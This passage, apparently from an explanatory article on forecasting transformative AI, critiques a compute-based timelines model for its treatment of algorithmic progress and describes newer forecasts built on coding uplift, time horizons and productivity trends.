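Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year. She used a lower rate because she expected progress on a narrow, well-defined task to be faster than progress toward transformative AI. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by then matching AlexNet was easy. Cotra had acknowledged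 that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

An error in the brain estimate could hardly have had the same effect. The training requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 10^11 to move the date by twenty years at 3.6-fold annual growth. If data grow with model size, the brain estimate would have to be off by a factor of about 360,000, which is 36 times the width of Carlsmith's range.

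The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that Cotra's complicated model depended heavily on one or two numbers and that she had spent her time on the wrong ones. His main concern was Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, and he mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later criticised the model as overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and price trends as fixed values instead of ranges. If Cotra had used ranges, a sensitivity analysis might have shown that the growth rate deserved more attention than the biology.

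Correcting the growth rate also changes how today's compute compares with the anchors. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be worth about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor but only about 1/1,400 of her short-horizon median. At 10.7-fold growth a year, closing that gap would take about three years. When Crox put Epoch AI's data into Davidson's model, he got a date of 2030 without changing any assumptions about the brain.

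### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still expresses progress in effective compute, but it uses the performance of AI systems to estimate how much is needed. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first estimated the effective compute this would require from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate.

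In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead called this trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August they preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough or how sharply the trend will curve upwards. They used coding uplift along with a method based on revenue in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

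Their simplest version needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 months × log2(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.5, the date would be five months later. Estimates of it differ by more than that. A METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which is probably too high.

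In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) brought their forecasts forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, an outcome that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance three months earlier. They now expect an AI system that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They base this on trends in AI systems' research judgment, reported gains in productivity and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, none of which would change with a new measurement of firing rates or silent synapses.

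Forecasts based on such trends have also been wrong, usually because they predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd correctly assumed that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation during use and better software for running agents would keep working, but he underestimated how quickly they would improve capabilities.
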